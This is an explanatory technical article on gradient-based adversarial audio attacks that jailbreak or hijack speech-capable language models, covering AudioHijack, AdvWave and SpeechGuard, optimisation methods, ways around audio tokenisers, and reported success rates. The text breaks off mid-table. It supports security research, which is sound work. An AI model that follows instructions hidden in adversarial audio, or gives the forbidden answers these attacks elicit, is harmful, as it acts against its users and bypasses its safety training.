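# Gradient-based adversarial audio against speech-capable language models and cascaded speech pipelines

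## How do voice systems turn sound into an answer, and what is an adversarial attack?

A speech-capable language model takes speech as input and answers in text or synthetic speech. Voice assistants, telephone agents and meeting tools run on such models. Adversarial audio is a recording that an attacker has altered to make a model respond in a way the attacker chose. The alteration can be slight enough that a listener notices nothing wrong. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses a copy of the model to calculate how each number in the recording affects the response, then changes the numbers accordingly.

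What an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on how the system processes sound. Voice systems follow one of two designs. In a cascaded pipeline, a speech recogniser turns speech into text, and a text-only language model answers the transcript. In an end-to-end audio model, the language model receives a numerical representation of the sound instead of a transcript.

### One request, two routes

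When someone says "set a timer for ten minutes", the microphone in both designs first produces a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure over time. At 16,000 readings a second, a common rate for speech, a two-second request becomes 32,000 numbers.

In a cascaded pipeline, the 32,000 numbers go to the speech recogniser. Its first part is an audio encoder, a network that turns the waveform into features, which are lists of numbers describing short stretches of sound. The rest of the recogniser turns the features into the text "Set a timer for ten minutes." The language model receives only this text. It writes a reply and, if the developer has connected a timer, a command with the duration filled in. The application starts the timer, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud.

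*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the recogniser, the language model and the speech generator as separate models, trained independently and connected by text. It lists three drawbacks of this design: running the models one after another takes time, information that text cannot carry is lost, and errors accumulate from one model to the next. If the recogniser writes "two minutes" where the speaker said "ten minutes", the language model cannot recover the right number. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends a chained pipeline (OpenAI's term for a cascade) to those who want to store the transcript, or run policy checks on it before the language model responds.

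In an end-to-end audio model, the same 32,000 numbers also enter an audio encoder, but the encoder's features then go into the language model. When a language model receives text, it converts each piece, known as a token, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes on those lists. Another small network brings the audio features to the same length as the embeddings, so they can go in one sequence with the embeddings of the developer's written instructions. The model computes its reply from the whole sequence. No component has to transcribe the words "ten minutes", and the input still contains the speaker's tone, the pace of the words and the other voice in the kitchen.

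Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, sets the difference out formally. Let A be the audio, T the transcript that a recogniser makes from it, and Y the correct result for some task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For the timer the surplus is close to zero, since the words settle what to do. For deciding whether a speaker is being sarcastic it can be large. The same notation shows why the design matters to an attacker: in a cascade, anything hidden in A can reach the language model only by way of T, a short string of words.

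An end-to-end model passes no written transcript between its parts, but it can still represent the words internally. Billa found the words of the transcript in the internal states of end-to-end models, which needed this text-like information to do their tasks. Unlike a cascade, though, an end-to-end model never has to commit to a single string of words and discard the rest.

### How sound enters the language model

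End-to-end models differ in the form in which sound arrives. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort them into three schemes. (This is a different group from the one behind AUDIOJAILBREAK; their attack has the name AudioHijack.)

The most common scheme uses continuous features. The encoder produces lists of numbers, and an adapter, often just a few neural network layers, projects them into the language model's text embedding space. Mistral AI's Voxtral works this way. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, cite it and Qwen3-Omni as recent examples of a speech encoder joined to a language model by a projection layer. The features can take any value, so a small change in the sound generally makes a small change in what the language model receives. Nine of the 13 models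 in the AudioHijack experiments use this scheme.

Other models use audio tokens, entries from a fixed list of sound codes. GLM-4-Voice is one of those that Chen and colleagues attacked in the AudioHijack work. Here the encoder still computes continuous features first, but the system then compares each feature with the entries of a codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

z = the k for which ‖e − c_k‖ is smallest

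where e is the feature and c_k is entry k of the codebook. The step is a kind of rounding. The language model looks up an embedding for each code, much as it would for a word, and the distance between the feature and its nearest entry is lost. How much that matters depends partly on the length of the list. SpeechGPT, an early model of this type, has 1,000 audio tokens, while GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,300.

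Kimi-Audio fuses the embeddings of audio tokens with projected continuous features, so the language model gets both the compact code and the acoustic detail.

The rounding step makes an attack harder. A slight change to a feature usually leaves its nearest codebook entry the same, but a large enough change switches it abruptly to another entry. Methods that trace the effect of a small change from the response back to the recording need every step to be smooth, so they fail here unless the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

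### Which products use which design

ChatGPT's voice feature has used both designs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the original version was a cascade of three models, and its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated audio within a single model. In July 2026 OpenAI began moving the feature to GPT-Live, which can take in and produce speech at the same time. At launch, users could still open Advanced Voice Mode and the cascaded Standard Voice Mode. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

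GPT-Live handles the conversation itself end-to-end. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a dedicated path that streams incoming audio straight into the voice model. Separately, a server uses transcripts to divide the conversation into on-screen messages and for parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems. A user who sees a transcript during a call therefore can't infer that the answer came from it.

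GPT-Live does not fit wholly into either category, as the kitchen timer example shows. Setting a timer means using a tool, and GPT-Live delegates tool use to a backend, which may be another OpenAI model or software that the developer runs. According to OpenAI's guide to delegation, a developer who runs the backend gets a signal that help is needed, but not the text of the request. The developer's application has to work out what the user wants from the transcript and its own records, and OpenAI warns that the transcript may contain mistakes. So the spoken reply can come from a model with direct access to the sound, while the action depends on a written transcript.

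Developers who build on OpenAI's models can use either design. Besides GPT-Live, OpenAI offers the Realtime API, in which one model interprets the audio, decides what to do and responds in speech. It also publishes starter code for a chained pipeline. Krčo and colleagues say cascades are still widely used because developers can swap the parts and keep their existing text models. A telephone agent or an app with a voice button may therefore use either design, and users can't easily tell which.

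Li and Crew (2026) announced Google's current voice model, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* that it succeeds Gemini 3.8 Live and runs in the Gemini app and in Search. The clearest evidence of its design comes from an earlier model in the line, which Google's developer page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* calls an "audio-to-audio model" and whose model card lists "Native Audio Capabilities" (Google DeepMind, 2026). Both descriptions fit an end-to-end model. Gemini 4 Live probably keeps this design, but that is an inference from the earlier model.

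OpenAI doesn't say in its two posts about GPT-Live whether the sound reaches the model as continuous features, audio tokens or both, a detail that matters to attackers. Google DeepMind also doesn't describe the architecture in its card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers who want to know exactly what they are attacking have mostly worked on models with published weights.

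### What the attacker changes

In the timer example, an attacker might want the model to answer "set a timer for ten minutes" with "Your timer is cancelled", which is the target response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it assigns some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to that sentence. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a lower loss means the target is more likely. If the model gives the target a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6, and at 1 in 2 it is about 0.7.

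The gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each input value increases. For the two-second request, it consists of 32,000 numbers, one per reading of the waveform. The attacker shifts every reading slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The total change to the recording is called the perturbation, and the attacker usually keeps it below a limit so that the recording still sounds like the original.

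To compute the gradient directly, the attacker needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the weights or gradients. They can only send in recordings and observe the output, or compute adversarial audio on another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. The distinction between the two settings is not always sharp. In the AudioHijack work, Chen and colleagues assume full access to the weights, pointing out that many providers publish their models and that others sell a service while releasing a close relative of the model behind it.

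### Who is attacking whom

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give a response its safety training should prevent. The attacker is usually the user, who controls the entire input, knows exactly what the request will be, and can try again after a failure. The user also has little reason to keep the perturbation quiet, since nobody else is listening.

In audio prompt injection, the victim is the user, because a third party supplies sound that makes the model follow the third party instead. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting, and a perturbation in the recording makes the assistant cancel the user's timer. The attacker here controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask, so the perturbation has to work with many possible questions. A perturbation that works across many recordings or requests is called universal. The user may also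 be listening, which limits how strange the recording can sound.

Cancelling a timer breaks no safety rule and is wrong here only because the user didn't ask for it. A model that had learned to refuse every dangerous request could still do it, so results on jailbreaks don't establish how well a model resists injection, or vice versa.

Pairing jailbreaks with users and injection with third parties is only approximate, though. In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues distinguish a "strong adversary", who fully controls the user's prompt, from a "weak adversary", who can only play a sound after the user has finished speaking and does not know in advance what the user will say. The weak adversary is a third party but still wants a response that safety training should prevent. When reading a study, it helps to ask separately who controls which part of the sound and what kind of response counts as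 a successful attack.

### How quiet is quiet?

Studies commonly report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. The formula is

10 × log₁₀ (energy of the original ÷ energy of the perturbation)

and a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. Take 60 decibels. Dividing by 10 gives 6, and 10 to the power of 6 is a million, so the original has a million times the energy of the perturbation. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, the size of the swings in the waveform, so the ratio of amplitudes is the square root of a million, or a thousand. If a typical reading in the speech is 3,000 on the scale of an ordinary 16-bit sound file, which runs to about 32,000, the perturbation typically moves it by 3. At 20 decibels the perturbation has a tenth of the original's amplitude, and at 0 decibels the two are equally strong.

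AudioHijack uses a slightly different definition, in which the numerator is the energy of the altered recording, including the perturbation. This makes almost no difference for quiet perturbations. But if the perturbation is as strong as the original recording and unrelated to it, the altered recording has twice the original's energy, so the result is 3 decibels instead of the 0 given by the formula above.

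The decibel ratio also doesn't measure how noticeable a change is, because it compares only total energies. A faint hiss in a silent passage may stand out, while a much stronger change that resembles the echo of a room may pass as part of the recording. AudioHijack shapes its perturbations to resemble such an echo. Partly for that reason, Chen and colleagues also report a measure of distance between the spectra of the original and altered audio and, for speech, standard scores for intelligibility and perceived quality.

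### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, which studies define differently. The strictest test of wording is an exact match, in which the target response must appear word for word in the output. A looser test requires only that the response open with a few words of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". Many jailbreaks aim for such an opening because they expect the model to continue from there. The other common method is to have a second language model, known as a judge, assess whether the whole response does what the attacker wanted.

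These tests can disagree about the same response. If a model begins "Sure, here is" and then declines the request, the attack succeeds on the test of the opening but fails according to a careful judge. If the model does what the attacker wanted but words it differently from the target text, the attack fails the exact-match test but succeeds according to the judge.

Chen and colleagues scored the AudioHijack attacks both by exact match and by whether three judge models found that the misbehaviour had occurred. Over 13,000 attempts on 13 models, the average exact-match rate ran from 89% to 95%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, and the judges' average rate ran from 84% to 94%. The gap was modest on average but wider on SpeechGPT, where the exact-match rates were 23% to 57% and the judges' rates 15% to 42%. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni scored slightly lower with the judges when the target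 was a false statement. Chen and colleagues found from the outputs that these two models were more likely to produce the false statement and then correct it.

When the goal is an action, the same study uses a stricter test. The model must call the tool, the call must have valid syntax, and it must run with the right name and arguments. For example, if 90 of 100 attempts produce a call, 81 of those calls are valid, and 73 of the valid ones run correctly, the success rate is 73%, whereas counting every attempted call would give 90%.

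Success rates from different studies therefore can't go into a single ranking, even when they concern the same model. Besides using different scoring rules, the studies test different tasks. Some compute a new perturbation for every request, while others test one perturbation on requests not used to compute it, as the AudioHijack experiments did with 100 new instructions for each target. The second task is harder, so a lower success rate on it may reflect a stronger attack.

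## Why can a small change in sound steer an end-to-end model?

A small change to a recording can steer an end-to-end model because the attacker alters every sample of the waveform at once, and all the alterations push the model towards the same response. Each alteration has almost no effect by itself, but ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz contain 160,000 samples, and the attacker can use the gradient to work out whether to raise or lower each one.

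### From the target response back to the waveform

The attacker starts by choosing a target response. An attacker hijacking the kitchen timer might choose "Your timer is cancelled". For jailbreaks, *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) used a short agreement followed by a restatement of the request, in the style of "Sure, here is how to bake a cake". *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model that begins with the unwanted text tends to continue with more of it.

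The next step is to measure the loss, and for this the model doesn't have to write anything. The attacker feeds in the recording together with the target text and reads off the probability that the model gives to each target token when the earlier ones are already in place:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the recording and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the target response. One run of the model gives all the terms.

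The attacker then traces the gradient back to the waveform. Software works backward from the loss through the language model, the adapter and the audio encoder, multiplying the slopes of the steps along the way. One backward run gives the slope of the loss for each of the 160,000 readings. Without this method, an attacker could find the same slopes by changing one reading at a time and rerunning the model, but that would take 160,000 runs.

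The standard way to use the gradient is projected gradient descent, which Peri and colleagues applied to speech. Lightly simplified, one step is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xᵢ), y)) ]

- xᵢ is the recording after i steps, and x₀ is the original.
- F is the model, y is the target response, and L(F(xᵢ), y) is the loss.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient, one number for each reading of the waveform.
- sign keeps only whether each of those numbers is positive or negative.
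- α is the step size, the distance that every reading moves in one step.
- Π is the projection. It returns any reading that has strayed more than a limit ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.

A reading might start at 0.2000 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a limit of 0.001 on its total change and a step of 0.0002. If raising this reading would raise the loss, the step lowers it to 0.1998. Five such steps bring it to 0.1990. A sixth would take it to 0.1988, which is past the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.1990. By then the other readings have also changed, and the slope at this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step raises it.

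An attack can discard the size of the gradient and keep only the sign if the only limit is that no reading may move by more than a fixed amount. Under that limit, to a first approximation, the loss drops most when every reading moves by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. A reading with a shallow slope contributes less, but moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

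The limit can also be a penalty added to the loss. In AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues use a penalty that grows as the altered recording sounds less natural, so the optimisation balances the strength of the attack against its audibility.

### A linear example

Suppose that a model's preference for the target response were a simple weighted sum of the readings:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each reading by 0.001. Each change then shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every shift raises the score, and 160,000 readings raise it by 1.6.

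With random signs, the shifts mostly cancel, and the remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of readings. The square root of 160,000 is 400, so the score moves by about 0.004, up or down. The aligned perturbation is equally strong but has 400 times the effect.

If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of the target response, adding 1.6 multiplies those odds by about five, which raises a probability of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 21. The random perturbation changes the odds by less than half a per cent. For speech with typical readings of about 0.09, both perturbations give a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 39 decibels.

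Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on real networks in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*. They optimised perturbations to push the features of several audio encoders away from their normal values, then measured the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. The rate reached 193% for HuBERT, one of the encoders used to compute the perturbations, compared with 10% for random noise of equal energy. When they shifted the optimised perturbation in time so that it no longer lined up with the speech, the rate fell to 14%.

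These perturbations were much louder than the one in the linear example. On a set of English recordings, the speech-to-perturbation ratio averaged about 16 decibels, so the perturbation had roughly 15% of the speech's amplitude. The perturbations also only garbled the content, rather than producing a chosen response. The comparison still confirms that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its energy.

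Unlike the weighted sum, a real model has slopes that change as the recording changes, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every small step. The effect was nonlinear in Zhang and colleagues' results for HuBERT, where raising the perturbation from half to three-quarters strength raised the error rate from 59% to 158%. A linear effect would have grown only by half.

Layers can also amplify a change. Zhang and colleagues compared HuBERT's features for clean and altered speech by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity fell from 0.88 where the sound entered the network to 0.08 at the last layer. For the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, it was still 0.85 at the last layer, so the amplification depends heavily on the encoder.

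The weights in the example are all the same size, but in a real recording some moments matter much more than others. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) measures this on Qwen3-Omni by dividing each recording into the short stretches that the encoder turns into features, about 60 on average, and computing each stretch's share of the gradient's energy. It argues that a jailbreak needs only a small subset of these stretches.

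Finally, the example has a single score, but a target response is a sequence of tokens, each of which must score higher than every other token the model might produce at that point. A perturbation that makes the first word more likely may therefore make the fourth less likely. Many small, coordinated changes still add up, but these complications mean that nobody can use a recording's length to calculate how quiet a successful perturbation will be.

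### Text, images and sound

Attacking a language model through typed text is harder. The attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding of the word "ten" and learn which small change to it would lower the loss, but no word has the resulting embedding. The attacker has to replace "ten" with another word, whose embedding may be so far away that the gradient at "ten" is a poor guide. Text attacks therefore use the gradient at most to list promising replacements, then run the model to find out which ones work.

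Audio samples take nearly continuous values. In an ordinary 16-bit file, the smallest change to a sample is about 0.00003, so limiting changes to 0.001 allows 32 steps in either direction. Pixels are coarser, with 256 levels per colour, but still allow small changes.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible image and text inputs. In MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images, one picture takes up as much of the input as 32 text tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible pictures of that size, against 10^128 possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The same arithmetic gives about 10^290,000 variants of a ten-second recording if each audio sample can change by up to 32 steps in either direction. A larger space is no easier to search blindly, so the extra variants help an attacker only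 when a gradient shows which changes to make.

Two studies from 2023 set the precedent for attacks on end-to-end audio models. In one, Carlini and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce chosen offensive words. Two existing text attacks, with up to 30 tokens under the attacker's control, succeeded in 0% to 8% of cases on Vicuna, a model trained to behave safely. Projected gradient descent on images succeeded every time on all four vision-language systems tested. The systems were broadly similar in design, but attacks on LLaVA needed changes at most about a third as large as attacks on the others.

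Carlini and colleagues used brute force on the small model GPT-2 to build test cases in which a successful text was known to exist, then ran the two text attacks on them. The better attack solved 11% of the cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore at least as likely to come from weak search methods as from a robust model, and Carlini and colleagues did not conclude that text models were safe. They conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed, and expected audio inputs to open up new vulnerabilities.

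Qi and colleagues compared text and image attacks on MiniGPT-4, using the same loss. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss, even when they allowed only faint changes to the image. On requests for disinformation, the model complied 49% of the time with an unaltered picture, 69% with the adversarial text and 91% with the strongest adversarial image. On requests about violence or crime, the text attack lowered compliance from 50% to 24%, while the strongest image raised it to 84% or more. Qi and colleagues were cautious about generalising, because no one had proved that images must be easier to attack and better text search could narrow the gap. Text attacks did improve, and Peri and colleagues cite work by Zou and others, also from 2023, that jailbroke text models with automatically optimised additions to the prompt.

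Audio models that use continuous features have proved similar to image models in this respect. The optimisation is almost the same, and Chen and colleagues' high success rates with AudioHijack come mostly from these audio models. But researchers have studied sound much less. The earlier surveys that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared with their *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* covered only text, or text and images.

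The parallel with images is weaker when the change has to be hidden. Limiting the change to each pixel is a fair way to approximate what people notice in a picture. Kang, Xu and Li (2025) point out in *AdvWave* that in audio, even a small perturbation can alter syllables and noticeably change what a listener hears. Limiting the change to each audio sample also doesn't stop the perturbation from sounding like electronic hiss, which is one reason AudioHijack imitates an echo.

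### Why audio tokens block the gradient

Audio tokens break the assumption, made so far, that a small change in the sound makes a small change in what the language model receives. Suppose the list of sound codes has two entries, at 0 and 1, and the encoder computes a feature of 0.40 for some moment of the recording, so the nearest code is 0. If the attacker raises the feature to 0.49, the nearest code is still 0. The language model receives the same input, so neither the response nor the loss can change. Once the feature passes 0.50, the code flips to 1, and the loss may jump.

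So the slope of the rounding step is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. The gradient at the waveform is the product of the slopes of every step between the sound and the loss, so a single zero slope makes the whole gradient zero. An attacker at 0.40 therefore can't learn from the gradient that code 1 would be better, or that reaching it requires a higher value. Kang and colleagues call this gradient shattering.

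One remedy is to replace the hard choice, for the purpose of computing the gradient, with a soft one. Each code gets a share that depends on its distance from the feature:

share of code k = exp(−dₖ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / τ)

Here dₖ is the distance from the feature to code k, the sum runs over all codes, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the nearest code dominates. At τ = 0.1, code 1's share is 12% for a feature at 0.40 and 45% for a feature at 0.49. Moving the feature between these points changed nothing under the hard rule, but now it changes the result smoothly, so the gradient can show whether more of code 1 would lower the loss.

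The temperature has to suit the spacing of the codes. At a temperature of 0.01, the share of code 1 at a feature of 0.40 is about two in a billion, which makes the gradient useless again. At a temperature of 1, the share barely changes as the feature moves from 0.40 to 0.49.

However, the real system never feeds the language model a blend of codes, so an attacker could end up with a recording that works on the blend but fails on the real tokens. In AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues address this by using the hard choice to compute the response and the soft shares only to compute the gradient. They also add random noise to the codes' scores so that the attack sometimes tries codes other than the nearest one.

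A cruder remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if it had passed the feature along unchanged. According to Chen and colleagues, this doesn't work for end-to-end audio models because the encoder's features and the language model's embeddings are lists of different lengths. Even where a substitute for the rounding step does work, its quality matters. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) examines sound codes as a protective step in front of a speech recogniser. It warns that a substitute can give the attacker weak or misleading directions if it ignores how the system selects codes, and it uses a soft approximation of the selection instead. A defence of this kind can therefore look strong because the attack on it was poor.

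Researchers had already met the same obstacle in image models. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a model that turns images into tokens, by replacing the tokenisation step with a continuous approximation. Their images made the model give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. They outperformed text attacks optimised for the same objective and used a third of the compute, despite having 50 times as many tokens to optimise.

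The attacker can also target the features before they are rounded, without using the gradient of the response, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their perturbations changed almost every code in the output of S3Tokenizer, a system that converts speech into audio tokens, with an error rate of 99.9%. Random noise of the same energy also changed 56% of the codes, so many of the features must already have been close to a boundary. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes an attack that pushes features towards the nearest boundary and needs only the tokeniser's weights. In the two-code example, it would compute that a feature at 0.40 is 0.10 from the boundary and push it in that direction.

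An attacker who wants a particular response has to produce specific codes, which is harder than scrambling them. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) report doing this with images in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They altered one image until its tokens matched those of another, and the language model then gave the other image's caption. They needed access to the tokeniser but not to the language model.

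### AdvWave: choose the tokens first, then the sound

AdvWave, the attack by Kang and colleagues, splits the problem at the rounding step. In the first phase, the attacker ignores sound and looks for a sequence of audio tokens that, appended to the tokens of the spoken request, makes the target response likely. The attacker builds this sequence from a fixed list of codes, so the search is much like a search over words.

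In the second phase the attacker looks for a sound that produces those tokens. Suppose the first phase chose code 1 for a given moment, where the feature is at 0.40. The attacker no longer has to predict what the language model will do, and only has to reduce the distance between the feature and code 1. That distance is now 0.60, and it shrinks smoothly as the feature rises. Once the feature passes 0.50, the token is correct. Kang and colleagues use a loss that also pushes the feature away from competing codes, so that it ends up safely past the boundary.

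The attack leaves the spoken request intact and adds a short noise after it, shaped to resemble a city sound such as a car horn. Kang and colleagues choose the target response to suit each model. They replace the harmful part of a request with something innocent, such as a cake recipe, record how the model begins its answer, and use that pattern as the target opening. SpeechGPT, for instance, often repeats the question before answering, so a target that starts with "Sure!" doesn't match how it usually begins. These tailored targets gave higher success rates than a fixed "Sure!" on all three models in the study.

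Kang and colleagues tested AdvWave on 520 spoken requests for help with illegal or unethical acts. A request counted as a success if a judge model found the answer harmful and on topic. Compared with the unaltered requests, AdvWave raised the success rate from 5% to 60% on SpeechGPT, from 2% to 88% on Qwen2-Audio, and from 52% to 75% on Llama-Omni.

According to Chen and colleagues' classification, SpeechGPT is the only one of these three models that turns its input into audio tokens. The other two use continuous features, so Kang and colleagues' method skips the first phase for them and goes directly from the response to the sound. Therefore, only the 60% on SpeechGPT shows how well the two-phase idea works. It is the lowest of the three results, but still about eleven times the rate without an attack.

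### Do audio tokens protect a model, or only make the attack harder to compute?

SpeechGPT was also the exception in the AudioHijack experiments, with exact-match rates of 23% to 57%, while the other models averaged above 91%. The others included GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use audio tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary size, since an attacker can make finer adjustments with more than 16,300 tokens than with SpeechGPT's 1,000.

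This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The three models also differ in their encoders, language models and training, and the researchers didn't vary the length of the list alone. Kang and colleagues also found SpeechGPT the hardest of their models to attack, but they offer a different reason, which is its extensive training on user conversations.

A rough calculation gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that a large difference in vocabulary size need not mean a large difference in how far the attacker has to push. If a feature were a single number, having 16 times as many codes would make the gaps between them 16 times narrower. But a feature is a list of many numbers, and if the codes were spread evenly over just ten dimensions, the boundaries would be closer by a factor of only about 1.3. Real codes are not evenly spread, so the calculation doesn't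 settle the question.

A short list even helps the attacker. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked SpeechGPT without using gradients. They added a few random audio tokens after a spoken request, tried substitutes at each position and kept whichever gave the lowest loss for the target response. Then they synthesised sound from the tokens and adjusted it until the model's encoder turned it back into the same tokens. With 1,000 codes, there are at most 999 substitutes to try at each position, compared with more than 16,000 on the longer lists. Over 60 forbidden questions, the average success rate was 89%, compared with 23% when they just read the questions aloud. The attack requires access to the loss, which ordinary users of a voice product don't have.

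The three attacks on SpeechGPT had quite different tasks:

| Attack | How it got past the rounding step | What the attacker could change | Success on SpeechGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioHijack (Chen and colleagues) | Soft choice between codes | One echo-like perturbation for 100 unseen requests | 23–57%, exact wording |
| AdvWave (Kang and colleagues) | Tokens first, then sound | A disguised noise after each request | 60%, judge model |
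| Token search (Ma and colleagues) | Trial of tokens without gradients, then sound | Extra sound after each request, with no disguise | 89%, mostly human inspection |

The rates go up as the attacker's task gets easier, as we would expect if the limits on the attacker mattered more than the tokens. The table can't prove this, because the scoring also changes from row to row. But the last row does show that a list of 1,000 tokens doesn't protect SpeechGPT from its own users, since for most of the questions there was a harmful sequence of tokens and a sound that produced it.

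The most direct evidence on the rounding step comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of StableToken, a tokeniser designed to withstand noise. They trained a small language model to recognise spoken commands from StableToken's features, once before rounding and once after it. Before rounding, the score was 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under attack. After rounding, it was 91.0, 89.5 and 27.9. The rounded features did slightly worse under attack, which suggests that rounding did not absorb the adversarial changes. The attack was meant to garble speech, though, and forcing a chosen response through the rounding step could be harder.

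Results for image tokenisers are similar. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a classifier built on the tokeniser UniTok. Its accuracy on an easy set of photographs fell from 99.2% to zero when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255. After they retrained the encoder on adversarial images without changing the list of codes, accuracy under attack was 92.1%. Since both versions used rounding, the resistance came from the encoder's training.

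On this evidence, audio tokens mainly make an attack harder to compute. They stop attackers from computing the gradient directly, but attackers have found at least three ways around this. Chen and colleagues still had to run 50% more optimisation steps on the token-based models than on the others.

It is not yet known whether a short list of tokens protects against quiet, general-purpose attacks like AudioHijack. For SpeechGPT, there may be few faint perturbations that force a given sentence whatever the user asks, or there may be many that the soft gradient is too crude to find. Carlini and colleagues' method for text attacks could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would first collect recordings known to work, then check whether the optimiser can find an equally good one from the unaltered sound. Ma and colleagues' method can supply such recordings when the added sound may be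 loud, but researchers would need another way to find the first quiet examples.

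## How reliably do white-box attacks jailbreak end-to-end models?

An attacker who has an end-to-end model's weights can nearly always make it begin a forbidden answer, but getting a complete answer is harder. When researchers compute a new perturbation for each request, their success rates range from about a third to 100%, partly because they define success differently.

### Quiet perturbations and random noise

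SpeechGuard was, as far as Peri and colleagues knew, the first study of jailbreaks against models that combine speech and language. The Amazon team began with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading text models both refused. Fifteen people read the questions aloud, and the team collected each one at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings. The targets were four speech models that the team had built and safety-trained itself, on top of language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Recordings that a model had answered unsafely before the attack didn't count. An attack succeeded if Claude 2.1, a text model, judged the response both unsafe and relevant to the question.

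The attacks succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings, at average signal-to-perturbation ratios of 62 to 68 decibels, which means the perturbation had less than a thousandth of the speech's amplitude. Peri and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation's loudness, but each attack stopped once it jailbroke the model, which usually took fewer than 20 steps on the Mistral-based models.

Peri and colleagues also added random noise at 30 and 60 decibels to check whether the attacks needed the gradient or whether any noise could break the safety training. They tried each recording three times and counted a success if any answer was unsafe and relevant. Noise succeeded on 0.3% to 7.3% of recordings. The 30-decibel noise had more than 1,500 times the energy of the adversarial perturbations, so loudness can't explain why the perturbations succeeded more often.

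The comparison wasn't quite even, since noise had three tries and an attack could succeed at any of up to 100 steps. This hardly matters for one Flan-T5 model, where noise never succeeded more than 0.6% of the time in three tries. At that rate, 100 independent tries would reach about 18%, far below the attack's 93%. On the model that noise jailbroke most often, 100 independent tries would reach 92%, close to the attack's 97%. Repeated tries on one question are unlikely to be independent, though, so the true figure would be lower. The attack was also much faster than noise, which would reach only about 40% on this model after 20 tries.

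Noise alone jailbroke SpeechGPT on 20% of recordings at 30 decibels and 22% at 60 decibels. A gradient-based attack with a 20% success rate on SpeechGPT would therefore be no more effective than noise, but without this control it would appear modestly effective.

### An agreeable opening is not yet a harmful answer

Peri and colleagues withheld their models for fear of misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* tested the same method, alongside its own, on three public models, using 50 harmful requests, each in two synthetic voices. The lenient score counts a response as a jailbreak if it doesn't open with a known refusal phrase. The strict score counts it if a judge model decides that it complies with the request.

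| Model | Request read aloud, no attack | Peri and colleagues' method | Method of *Sparse Tokens Suffice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% lenient, 0% strict | 100% lenient, 42% strict | 100% lenient, 87% strict |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19% lenient, 1% strict | 94% lenient, 49% strict | 100% lenient, 65% strict |
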